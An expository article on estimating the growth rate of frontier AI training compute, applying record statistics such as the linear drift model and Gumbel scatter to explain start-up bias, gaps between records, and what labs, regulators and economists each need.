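# Estimating the growth of frontier AI from record-holding models alone

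## How the growth of frontier training compute is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, until the model does its task well, and every adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

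Training compute has grown so much that researchers describe the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains the main public database on the subject. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That is an increase of 67 times, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, in under three years.

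What counts as training is partly a matter of convention. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then post-train it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. This figure includes post-training, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Counting only pretraining would give a smaller number for the same model.

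### Why forecasters and regulators follow the largest runs

Larger training runs have generally produced better models. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to increases in scale. Compute also depends on infrastructure such as chip factories, data centres and power plants, which can be counted and take years to build. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that the source of progress therefore matters for any forecast. If most of the gains came from more compute, shortages of chips and electricity could eventually slow them down, whereas better algorithms face no such physical limits.

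Regulators also use training compute to decide which models a law covers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists reasons for doing so: compute correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, and developers can measure it early. The EU AI Act places additional requirements on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model of that size, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 by June 2025.

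The faster frontier training compute grows, the sooner a fixed threshold falls behind it. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at today's record will be a tenth of the record in about 17 months. At fourfold growth, this takes about 20 months. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any given threshold will rise at an accelerating pace, and an error in the growth rate directly affects such projections.

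The link between compute and capability has loosened, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had more pretraining than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. According to McCandlish's disclosure, some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP also pushed the frontier of capabilities forward. He concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expect. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家. "Frontier" in the compute literature should therefore be read narrowly as the largest training runs, which may not include the best model at a given moment.

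### From estimates to a growth rate

The usual method has four steps, and it begins with the collection of estimates. Developers seldom publish the compute of their models, so researchers reconstruct it, either from the model's architecture and the amount of training data or from the hardware and the length of the run. The hardware route is a multiplication:

compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

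Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. If a developer ran 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Each factor may be a guess. Even the speed of a known chip depends on the arithmetic precision the developer chose, and Epoch AI assumes the most likely precision when that choice is undisclosed. Bachler warns that the resulting estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

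Analysts then choose which models to include. A record is a model trained with more compute than every earlier model in the series. The running maximum is the largest value up to each date, so on a chart it rises at each record and stays level in between. Because records are few, analysts usually include more models by using a top-N rule, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the N largest at its release. With N = 1, the rule selects only the records. Larger models released later do not remove a model from the sample, because the rule considers only models that existed on its release date.

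In one such selection, Epoch AI dropped models fine-tuned from an existing base model, then those outside the top 10 by training compute at release, then those published before 2018, which left 63 models. For a separate analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, it kept only language models, took the top 5 at publication and started in 2020, which left 42. The databases these models come from hold thousands of entries.

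The third step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the release date:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + error

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, a is the height of the line at date zero, and b is its slope. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a log scale because multiplying compute by a constant factor each year adds a constant amount to its logarithm. Ordinary least squares chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope b is in orders of magnitude per year.

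The last step converts the slope, b, into a growth rate and a doubling time. The growth rate is 10 to the power b, the factor by which compute multiplies each year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b. For example, growth of 5x a year corresponds to a slope of log₁₀ 5 = 0.699 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 = 5.2 months.

The example below shows the whole calculation for four models, each the largest known when it appeared. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

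| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3×10²³ | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10²⁵ | 25.30 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 26.70 |

A least-squares fit gives a slope of 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, which is growth of 4.3x a year and a doubling time of 5.7 months. All four points lie within about 12% of the line, which is suspiciously close for estimates that could each be wrong by a factor of several. The close fit is partly luck and partly a result of the choice of models, since the table omits every model that fell well short of the line.

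### The current headline and its interval

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, based on a fit to top-5 models. This is the upper end of the 4–5x range that Epoch AI recommended as a summary in May 2024.

The dashboard gives no interval, but Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of its main findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x per year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The summary lists Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

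The headline covers only models with known training compute. Half of notable models have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year, according to Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. The dashboard's numbers also suggest this gap. Epoch AI puts the total rise along the top-5 trend since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. Counted from January 2020, that ends in autumn 2025, about a year before the date on the dashboard. Both figures are rounded, so the true end point could be some months later, but the headline probably rests on few models from 2026.

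A confidence interval is a range for an unknown quantity, such as the growth rate, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases. Epoch AI's published analyses compute these intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the statistic on each. The spread of the recomputed values estimates how much the statistic would vary across new datasets. For the 63 models since 2018, Epoch AI drew 500 samples and refitted the line to each. The median growth rate was 4.17x a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 3.74x and 4.62x.

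The same analysis breaks the growth into three parts. Each year, chip speed grew by 1.41x, the number of chips in a cluster by 1.69x, and the length of training runs by 1.53x. Their product is 3.6x, somewhat below the direct estimate, because each series lacks data for different models. The breakdown is a useful check on the total, but extrapolating the trend is risky because training runs cannot keep getting longer by half every year.

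Forecasters need a prediction interval, which is a range for a future observation, such as the compute of the largest run in 2029. It is wider than a confidence interval because it has to cover future scatter and changes of trend as well as uncertainty in the slope. Uncertainty in the slope alone can make a large difference over time. Three years of growth multiplies compute by 64 at 4x per year and by 216 at 6x per year.

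### What a line through record-holders describes

The method fits a trend to the chosen models as if they were an ordinary sample, but each was chosen because it was large compared with its predecessors. If the sample contains only records, each model is by definition larger than the last, so the fitted line slopes upward whatever the underlying trend, even if the distribution of model sizes stays the same from year to year.

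A top-N rule reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The first N models in a series always qualify, while later ones must rank in the top N of a growing number of models. A sample that begins at the start of the series therefore shifts from typical models towards exceptional ones, which steepens the fitted line. Epoch's analysts rank the models before restricting the sample by date, so their fits escape the worst of this start-up effect. The remaining distortion depends on how many models appear each year and how widely they differ in size. One cannot tell from the fitted line alone whether this distortion is large or trivial.

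A related weakness is that the interval for the slope leaves out variation in which models pass the filter. Whether a model passes depends on every earlier model, so without one giant run, some model just below the cut would have counted. The bootstrap resamples only the 63 models that passed, as though they were independent and their membership were fixed in advance. For the maximum itself, the ordinary bootstrap fails outright.

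A fit to records also leaves out the time since the last record. The line through the four models above ends in July 2025. No larger run was publicly known by September 2026, but those fourteen months do not affect the slope of 4.3x a year. Averaged over the whole period from May 2020 to September 2026, the same total rise is about 3.2x a year. Undisclosed runs may account for the difference, the frontier may have slowed, or a wait of that length may be normal for a series with this much scatter. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing how often new records should occur in a series with both a trend and random scatter.

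## What record statistics say about chance and trend

Statisticians have studied records for decades, mostly in weather, floods and athletics. Their results show how often a series breaks its own record, and how fast its running maximum rises, when the underlying process is not improving. These rates are a baseline for AI, and only growth beyond it is evidence of progress.

### Records without progress

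Suppose that the training compute of each new model is a random draw from one fixed distribution, so that every size of model is exactly as likely this year as last year, and that the draws do not influence one another. The first model is a record by default. The second beats the first with probability 1/2, since neither has an advantage. Among three models each has the same chance of being the largest, so the third is a record with probability 1/3. In general the largest of the first n models is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, and the chance that it is in the last one is

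p_n = 1/n

The record rate is the probability that the nth observation is a record. It equals 1/n if the draws are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, compare this to shuffling sticks of different lengths, where the last stick is as likely to be the longest as any other. The result holds for any distribution in which exact ties cannot occur.

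The expected number of records among n models is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The sum grows slowly. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* gives 5.19 expected records in 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 1.88. The expected number rises to 7.49 in a thousand draws and only 14.39 in a million.

Glick checked the formula against 65 years of monthly weather data from Vancouver. The formula predicts 4.76 records in a 65-year series. Glick counted record highs and record lows in the twelve monthly precipitation series, reading each one both forwards and backwards, and the 48 counts averaged 4.77.

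In the same Vancouver data, February precipitation set records in 1900, 1901, 1902, 1918 and 1961, rising from 5.95 to 15.26 inches. A least-squares line through all 65 Februaries climbs 0.2 inches a decade, which is within the range that chance alone would produce. A line through only the five records climbs 1.3 inches a decade, so anyone who saw only those years would conclude that Vancouver was rapidly getting wetter.

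Athletics is a harder case because some of the progress is real. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, took the winning results of 22 men's events at the German championships from 1973 to 1984. From the average and spread for each event, they predicted the best result of the following twelve years, assuming that ability stayed constant. Only the discus, the 110 m hurdles and the two walking races fell clearly outside the predicted range, all with better results than predicted. Improvements in the other events were about what more competitions alone would produce. The share of events with real progress was considerably larger in worldwide results, so the method can detect a trend.

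Waits between records also become very long. After n draws without a trend, the chance that the next n draws bring no record is n/2n, or one half, because the largest of all 2n draws is equally likely to lie in either half of the series. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) notes that the average waiting time between records is infinite. A series with no trend therefore sets many records early and then appears to stall, although the underlying process has not changed.

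### How far the maximum rises

The size of records depends on the distribution, although their number does not. If F(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, then the largest of N independent draws falls below x with probability F(x)^N. How quickly the maximum rises with N therefore depends on how fast the probability of very large values falls off in the distribution's upper tail. For large N, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) estimates the typical maximum as the level that one draw in N exceeds.

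The maximum of many draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, can approach only three limiting distributions, and statisticians sort the original distributions into classes accordingly.

- The Weibull class contains distributions with an upper limit. The maximum creeps towards the limit and then has almost nowhere left to go.
- The Gumbel class contains, among others, distributions without a limit whose tails fall faster than any power of x. For an exponential tail the maximum grows as ln N, and for the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as roughly √(2 ln N).
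- The Fréchet class contains distributions with power-law tails. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^α, the maximum grows as N^(1/α), so it multiplies by a constant factor each time N doubles.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that real samples approach these limits extremely slowly. The table below therefore gives the exact average of the largest draw for samples of a given size, measured in standard deviations above the mean. All five distributions have the same standard deviation.

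| Distribution | Class | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Weibull | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Normal | Gumbel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Gumbel | Gumbel | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Exponential | Gumbel | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Power law, α = 3 | Fréchet | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 |

The distributions are hard to tell apart with ten draws, but with a thousand, the expected maximum differs by a factor of eight between the top and bottom rows.

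Growth rates depend on the logarithm of compute, for which the Gumbel class is the natural choice. The logarithm falls in this class if compute has a power-law tail, which makes the logarithm's tail exponential, or if compute is log-normal, which makes its logarithm normal. A Weibull-class distribution would fit if budgets or chip supply set a hard ceiling in each period. A power law in log compute is implausible because it would require occasional models many orders of magnitude larger than any developer could pay for.

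The Gumbel distribution itself, which gives its name to the class, is a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. It has the formula

F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/b))

The scale b measures the width of the curve and is unrelated to the slope b of a fitted line. The standard deviation is 1.28 times b. The largest of n Gumbel draws also follows a Gumbel distribution with the same width, and its average is b × ln n higher than that of a single draw.

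Chance alone can produce apparent growth in the record. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and log compute varies with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. One order of magnitude is 2.30 in natural logs, so the scale parameter b is 2.30/1.28, or about 1.8. Even if typical models do not improve, the running maximum rises by 1.8 × ln 101 = 8.3 natural-log units between the first release and the 101st, five years later, which is a growth rate of 5.2x a year. Over the next five years, it grows only 1.3x a year.

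### Adding a trend

The simplest model with progress is the linear drift model, which Ballerini and Resnick introduced in the 1980s to describe athletic records in an improving population. It makes each observation the sum of a steady trend and independent random scatter:

X_n = Y_n + c × n

X_n is the log compute of the nth model, Y_n is the scatter, which has the same distribution for every model, and c is the drift, the amount by which the typical model's log compute grows from one release to the next. Despite its simplicity, this statistical model has done well on real data. Franke and colleagues report that a normal distribution with a linear trend reproduced the frequency of record temperatures at European and American weather stations.

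A new model is a record if it exceeds every earlier one. The trend rises by c per step, so a model released i steps earlier prevents a record only if its scatter was higher than the new model's by more than c × i. The probability of a record has a simple formula if the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, but not for most other distributions.

Under Gumbel scatter, raising the bar by c × i is equivalent to raising F to a power:

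F(y + c × i) = F(y)^(α^i), where α = e^(−c/b)

A rival from i releases ago therefore counts as only a fraction α^i of a contemporary rival. In a series without a trend, a model with k rivals is a record with probability 1/(k + 1), and the integral behind this result also holds when k is a fraction. Adding up all the fractional rivals gives

p_n = 1 / (1 + α + α² + ... + α^(n−1)) = (1 − e^(−c/b)) / (1 − e^(−nc/b))

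Franke and colleagues give this formula for a scale of one. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, prove the rule that extends it to any scale, which is to divide the drift by b. When c is zero the formula reduces to 1/n. When c is positive the record rate stops falling and settles at

p = 1 − e^(−c/b)

The ratio of drift to scatter is therefore what matters. The following AI example is an illustration that puts round values into the published formulas, which were developed for temperatures, sport and evolution. It assumes typical growth of 4x a year, 20 releases a year and the same scatter as before. That growth is 1.386 a year in natural logs, so c is 0.069 per release, c/b is 0.039 and α is 0.962. A model released a year ago counts as 0.46 of a rival, and one released five years ago as 0.02. In the long run these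 fractions, including 1 for the newcomer, add up to 26.4, so one release in 26 is a record, or about one every sixteen months.

This bears on the fourteen months without a known record after Grok 4. In the settled state each release fails to set a record with probability e^(−c/b). Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, confirm that with Gumbel scatter one record makes the next neither more nor less likely, so the probabilities multiply. If g is the yearly trend in natural logs, the chance of no record for T years is

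e^(−gT/b)

With the values above, a gap of fourteen months or more has a probability of 41%. If the scatter is half as wide, the probability falls to 17%. Neither figure is low enough to show that the frontier has slowed, and a few more months without a record would lower them only gradually. The calculation assumes Gumbel scatter. With normal scatter, records come more often for the same drift, so a long gap would be somewhat more surprising. Wergen and colleagues also found that under normal scatter, two records in a row are rarer than their separate probabilities suggest, whereas under power-law scatter, records tend to cluster.

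### When heavy tails hide the trend

In general, the wider the tail of the scatter, the less a given trend shows up in the records. Franke and colleagues worked out how much a small drift adds to the record rate of 1/n in each extreme-value class. With scatter from the Weibull class, which is bounded, the addition grows as a power of n, because old models soon fall behind by more than the full range of the scatter and can no longer block a newcomer. With exponential scatter the addition is constant, and with normal scatter it grows very slowly. With a power-law tail it shrinks as the series gets longer.

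Ballerini and Resnick proved that, with a positive trend, the record rate settles above zero if the scatter has a finite mean. Gouet and colleagues showed that this happens if and only if the upper tail of the scatter has a finite mean. If it does not, the record rate falls to zero however strong the trend, just as it would with no trend.

Wergen and colleagues argue this informally by counting the older models that still exceed a newcomer of fixed value. The probability that the model from j releases ago does so is the probability that its scatter exceeded the newcomer's by at least c × j. If the tail of the scatter falls faster than 1/x, these probabilities have a finite sum over the entire past, and a newcomer has a real chance of beating every older model. If the tail falls as 1/x or more slowly, the sum is infinite, and a long enough past almost certainly contains an exceptional model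 that the trend has not yet overtaken.

Gouet and colleagues solve one such case exactly. The scatter exceeds a high level x with probability about b/x, and the drift per release equals the scale b, which is a very strong trend. The record rate is then ln n/(n − 1), or 4.7% at the hundredth release and 0.7% at the thousandth. Gumbel scatter with the same ratio of drift to scale would give a steady rate of 63%. At the borderline between the two regimes, the outcome depends on the exact size of the drift, according to Franke and colleagues. De Haan and Verkade (1987), in *On extreme-value theory in the presence of a trend*, studied trends too weak to destroy the behaviour the maximum would have without a trend.

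If the analyst works with the logarithm of training compute, an infinite mean is mostly a theoretical worry, because it would require far more extreme outliers than any plausible budget allows. A moderately heavy tail could still matter. Over a few dozen releases, it can look much like a heavier one, and a single giant run can hold the record for years while typical models keep growing at their usual pace.

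### The start-up bias

The Gumbel case also shows how far the running maximum rises above the trend. Call the maximum after n releases M_n. It lies below x only if all n models do, so its probability is the product of n Gumbel terms:

P(M_n ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x/b) × (e^(c/b) + e^(2c/b) + ... + e^(nc/b)))

Taking the largest term, e^(nc/b), out of the bracket leaves 1 + α + ... + α^(n−1), which is 1/p_n. The running maximum is therefore another Gumbel variable with the same scale b, shifted upwards by nc + b × ln(1/p_n). For the first release the shift is just c, because p_1 is 1. The expected rise between release 1 and release n is then

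(n − 1) × c + b × ln(1/p_n)

The first term is the trend. The second is the start-up bias, the amount the maximum gains from being the best of a growing number of effective rivals. With no trend, the bias equals b × ln n, the purely random growth calculated earlier. With a trend, 1/p_n levels off, and so does the bias.

In the example, the expected running maximum grows 12.9x a year over the first five years, more than three times the true rate of 4x, and 4.03x a year over the next five. In the next table, the excess is the factor by which the maximum has outgrown the trend since the first release. Averages are taken over logarithms.

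| Years since start | Release | Chance of a record | Excess over the trend | Growth in the preceding year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1x | – |
| 1 | 21 | 6.8% | 124x | 497x |
| 2 | 41 | 4.8% | 236x | 7.6x |
| 3 | 61 | 4.2% | 298x | 5.1x |
| 4 | 81 | 4.0% | 329x | 4.4x |
| 5 | 101 | 3.9% | 344x | 4.2x |
| 10 | 201 | 3.8% | 356x | 4.0x |

Most of the bias comes from the first year, when the series moves from one arbitrary model to the best of 21. The 12.9x figure compares only the two end points, so it includes the whole jump. A least-squares line fitted to the running maximum at all 101 releases is less affected by the jump, but it still gives about 6.8x a year, which is far too high. Records are also more frequent early on, with about 7.5 expected in the first hundred releases and 3.8 in the next hundred, although typical models grow at the same pace throughout.

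These are averages over many hypothetical histories, but we can observe only one. Under Gumbel scatter, the running maximum always has the same standard deviation as a single model, which here is one order of magnitude. Growth measured between the end points of the first five years of a single history could easily be anywhere from 7x to 25x a year.

The bias fades because old models become less competitive. Each new release adds one rival, while the trend reduces the weight of all the existing ones by the factor α. The effective number of rivals therefore grows at first, then levels off near 26. After that, the running maximum still lies well above the typical model, but the gap no longer grows, so it raises the level of the line without changing its slope.

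The distortion lasts longer when the scatter, b, is larger relative to the yearly trend, g. In the example, b/g is 1.3 years, the time the trend takes to rise by b. After three years, the remaining excess adds only a further 20% of growth in total. With half the scatter, the distortion fades twice as fast, and growth between the end points of the first five years is 6.4x a year. Scatter with a thinner tail than the Gumbel distribution, such as normal scatter, would also produce a smaller bias. The calculation assumes a constant 20 releases a year, and a rising number would raise the maximum further.

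### A series that starts with a giant

So far the first model in the series has been an ordinary one, but analysts often start at a landmark model, which is usually large. In the example, the maximum eventually settles at about 360 times the size of the typical model of its time. If the first model is already at that ratio, the maximum's long-run growth matches the trend. A smaller first model biases the growth rate upwards, and a larger one biases it downwards.

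Suppose the first model is ten times larger still, or 3,600 times the typical model. It stays the record for more than two years in about half of all histories, because the trend first has to make up the lead. After five years, typical models have grown by a factor of about 1,000, but the running maximum has grown by a factor of only about 100, so the measured growth rate is 2.5x a year. On a chart, such a start looks like a long flat stretch followed by a return to the usual pace, which is easy to mistake for a slowdown and a recovery.

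Gembris and colleagues faced the same difficulty in athletics, where a record often predates the period under study. They describe two remedies. The first takes the expected value of whichever is larger, the old record or the best new result. The second estimates how many years of competition would normally have produced the standing record, and starts counting from that number of years instead of from one. They found that the two gave almost identical forecasts. Both require an estimate of the average and spread of ordinary results, which a list of records alone does not provide.

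Starting the line from GPT-3 to Grok 4 at a record would not by itself bias it, at least if the scatter around the trend follows a Gumbel distribution. Franke and colleagues note that the height of a record is then independent of when records occur. On average, a new record is as far above the trend as the running maximum is on any other date. The line would be biased if the analyst chose GPT-3 as the starting point because it was exceptionally large even for a record.

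Epoch AI ranks models before restricting the dates, which removes nearly all of the upward bias if the earlier history covers several multiples of b/g. This doesn't correct for an unusually large model in the first year of the fit. Moving the start date by a year in each direction is an easy check for that, since a growth rate that depends on one early model will change noticeably when that model drops out.

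## Typical growth, frontier growth and the number of competitors

An estimate is biased when its average differs from the quantity the analyst wants to know, so a growth rate fitted to record-holders is biased for some purposes and accurate for others. The start-up jump described above is a real rise in the running maximum. It misleads only readers who mistake it for progress in ordinary models or expect it to continue.

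Such a rate can refer to any of three quantities. Typical growth is the rate at which the middle of the population of models rises. Frontier growth is the rate at which the running maximum rises. The expected size of the next record is the factor by which the next record-holder is expected to exceed the current one, whenever it appears.

In the linear drift model with a steady flow of releases, typical and frontier growth agree once the start-up effect has faded. The running maximum then rises each year by the yearly trend, g, on average. With Gumbel scatter of scale b, about g/b records occur each year, so the average jump is g ÷ (g/b) = b. Faster progress makes records more frequent but doesn't change their size. With b = 1.8, the value used so far, the average log jump corresponds to a factor of 6, and half of all jumps are smaller than 3.5x.

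The actual jumps give a rough check on b. Epoch AI's estimates add two record-holders to the earlier table: GPT-4 Turbo (2.2×10²⁵ FLOP), just after GPT-4, and Grok 3 (4.6×10²⁶), just before Grok 4. The four jumps from GPT-4 to Grok 4 average 0.8 in natural logs. Two of them are smaller than the likely error of the estimates. Merging those two with their neighbours raises the average to 1.6, which is probably too high because merging removes only small jumps. Four jumps are too few to settle b, but it may well be nearer 1 than 1.8, so some of the calculations below also use 0.9.

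### Records from numbers alone

The linear drift model improves the competitors and keeps their number per year constant. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, describes the opposite case, a model that Yang built to explain why Olympic records fall so often. Every competitor comes from the same unchanging distribution, but each round has more competitors than the last. If N_k competitors appear in round k, each competitor so far is equally likely to hold the best result, so the chance that round n brings a record is that round's share of the total:

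P_n = N_n / (N_1 + N_2 + ... + N_n)

If the number of competitors grows by a factor a each round, the share settles at (a − 1)/a. As with the 1/n rule, the shape of the distribution does not matter.

Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by a factor of about 1.08 between one Olympic Games and the next. That growth alone would give a 7.4% chance of a record at each Games, or about one record every 54 years. Records actually fall far more often, so Yang concluded that population growth was not the main reason. That result prompted Ballerini and Resnick to study improving populations instead.

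Under the same formula, growth in the number of AI models can explain only part of the growth in the record. If the number of models grew 18% a year, the fastest of the published long-run rates given below, and typical models did not improve, a new record would be set in about one year in seven. The record would then rise by about 1.3x a year, even with b at 1.8. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 it rose by about 3.9x a year, so most of that rise must come from growth in the models themselves.

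Gembris and colleagues also applied their test, described above for the German championships, to worldwide athletics, using the best annual results of the 1980s to predict the best of the 1990s. Results in 11 of the 19 events differed from the prediction by more than two standard errors. They were better than predicted in nine of these, eight of them running events, and worse in the discus and the hammer. Gembris and colleagues say their forecasts were more reliable than those of an earlier study because they used every year's best result, while the earlier study used only the records.

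They treat an increase in participants as a compression of the time axis. If twice as many athletes compete each year, one year gives the record as many chances to rise as two years did before. The effect is weak when results are normally distributed, because the expected best result depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of competitors. German reunification raised the population from about 60 to 80 million but had little visible effect on championship results outside the walking events. A championship event also usually has only 10 to 30 entrants, and that number can change independently of the population. The same problem arises in AI, because the number of models in a database may be a poor guide to the number that could plausibly set a record.

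### Numbers and trend together

AI has both a trend and a changing number of releases. Let the number of releases a year grow at rate r, in natural logs. Under Gumbel scatter, a model released at date t contributes a weight of e^(gt/b) to the distribution of the running maximum, as in the derivation of the start-up bias. Later models carry larger weights, and there are more of them, so the total weight grows as e^((g/b + r)t). The average running maximum is b times the logarithm of that total, plus a constant. In the long run it therefore rises each year by

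b × (g/b + r) = g + b × r

The first term is typical growth and the second is the effect of entry. If typical growth is 4x a year, g is 1.386. If releases double every two years, r is 0.347, and with b at 1.8 the second term is 0.624. The terms sum to 2.010, so the frontier grows 7.5x a year while typical growth is still 4x. With b at 0.9, the frontier grows 5.5x a year.

The record grows faster only while the number of releases keeps rising. If the number doubles once and then stays constant, the natural log of the record eventually ends up b × ln 2 higher than it would have been, a factor of 3.5 when b is 1.8, and growth returns to 4x.

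Entry also shortens the wait between records, because records arrive at a rate of g/b + r per year. In the example, entry raises this rate from 0.77 to 1.12 and lowers the chance of a gap at least as long as the fourteen months after Grok 4 from 41% to 27%. A gap of that length is still no evidence of a slowdown.

Thinner tails weaken the effect. Under normal scatter with standard deviation σ, the best of N contemporaries lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, to leading order. If N grows at rate r, this gap widens by σr/√(2 ln N) a year, which adds to frontier growth. With σ equal to one order of magnitude and 100 competitors, the addition is 0.26 and the frontier grows 5.2x a year. With 1,000 competitors it grows 5.0x, and the addition keeps shrinking as N grows. Under a hard ceiling on run size, extra competitors add almost nothing to frontier growth.

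The frontier can also grow faster than the typical model if the spread between models widens. Krug showed that if the scatter has an exponential tail and its width grows as a power of time, the number of records grows as (ln n)² instead of ln n. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found no clear trend in the shape of the compute distribution between 2010 and 2024, though the shape varied considerably from year to year.

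### Which rate a lab, a regulator and an economist need

A lab that wants its next model, due in 18 months, to be the largest in the world needs to plan with frontier growth. If the frontier grows 4x a year, the record will on average be 8 times today's by then, and at 7.5x a year it will be about 20 times. A lab that planned with typical growth of 4x when the frontier was rising at 7.5x would have less than half the compute it needed. If the lab only wants to keep its place among ordinary competitors, planning with frontier growth would give it more than twice the compute it needed. The size of the next record affects how much margin to leave, because a rival may set a record before the release date. With b between 0.9 and 1.8, the median jump is between 1.9x and 3.5x.

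A regulator setting a threshold may need both rates. Frontier growth gives the approximate date when the first model will cross it. If the threshold is ten times today's record, that is about 14 months away at the frontier rate of 7.5x a year, whereas the typical rate of 4x would give 20 months. Typical growth gives the approximate date when ordinary models will reach a threshold set at today's record. In the earlier example the record was about 360 times above the typical model, a gap that takes 4.2 years to close at 4x a year. The frontier rate would give 2.9 years, which is more than a year too early. Forecasting how many models will pass a threshold also requires the number of releases and the spread.

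An economist measuring industry investment needs the growth rate of training compute summed over all models, which can differ from both the typical and the frontier rate. If b is below 1, a training run has a finite expected size, and total compute grows at g + r, or 5.7x a year if releases double every two years. If b is above 1, the tail is so heavy that a few giant runs dominate the sum, and the total grows at the same rate as the frontier.

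Spending grows more slowly than compute because chips become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, and that the cost of training is growing 3.5x a year while compute grows 5x. Training runs are only part of the industry's investment. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

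Chip sales give a broader measure. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, and dividing by 1.49 implies that spending has grown about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a matching 70% yearly growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Reading the 5x headline as the growth of investment would overstate the yearly factor about threefold.

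### How fast the field has grown

In published counts, the number of new models has grown much more slowly than doubling every two years. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, meaning those that were state of the art, highly cited or historically important. The database held 50 notable models from 2020, 119 from 2023, 98 from 2024 and 95 from 2025. Some of the recent fall may be a reporting lag, because a small model may take years to collect enough citations to qualify and Epoch AI adds models retrospectively.

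Epoch AI counted only notable models with a compute estimate and found that their number has grown 18% a year since 2010. It also counted the models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their number grew 11% a year, but the trend is weak and the median year had only three such models. The next table applies the formula to these rates, with typical growth held at 4x a year.

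| Growth in the number of models | Per year | Frontier growth, b = 1.8 | Frontier growth, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2023–2025 | −11% | 3.3x | 3.6x |
| Constant number | 0% | 4.0x | 4.0x |
| Models near the record, since 2010 | 11% | 4.8x | 4.4x |
| Notable models with known compute, since 2010 | 18% | 5.4x | 4.6x |
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 7.5x | 5.5x |

The first row applies a long-run formula to two years of data, so it shows only the direction of the effect. On the longer records, entry raises the yearly growth factor by a tenth to a third. Published estimates of 4x and 5x differ by about that much, so entry could explain a gap of that size between typical and frontier growth. However, the calculation assumes that an additional model is as likely to be enormous as any other model released at that time.

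### A few labs that choose their compute

The assumption is hard to defend at the frontier. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models, and the five record-holders from GPT-4 to Grok 4 came from only three developers. A new model from a small company with a thousandth of OpenAI's budget raises the count by one but barely changes the chance of a record.

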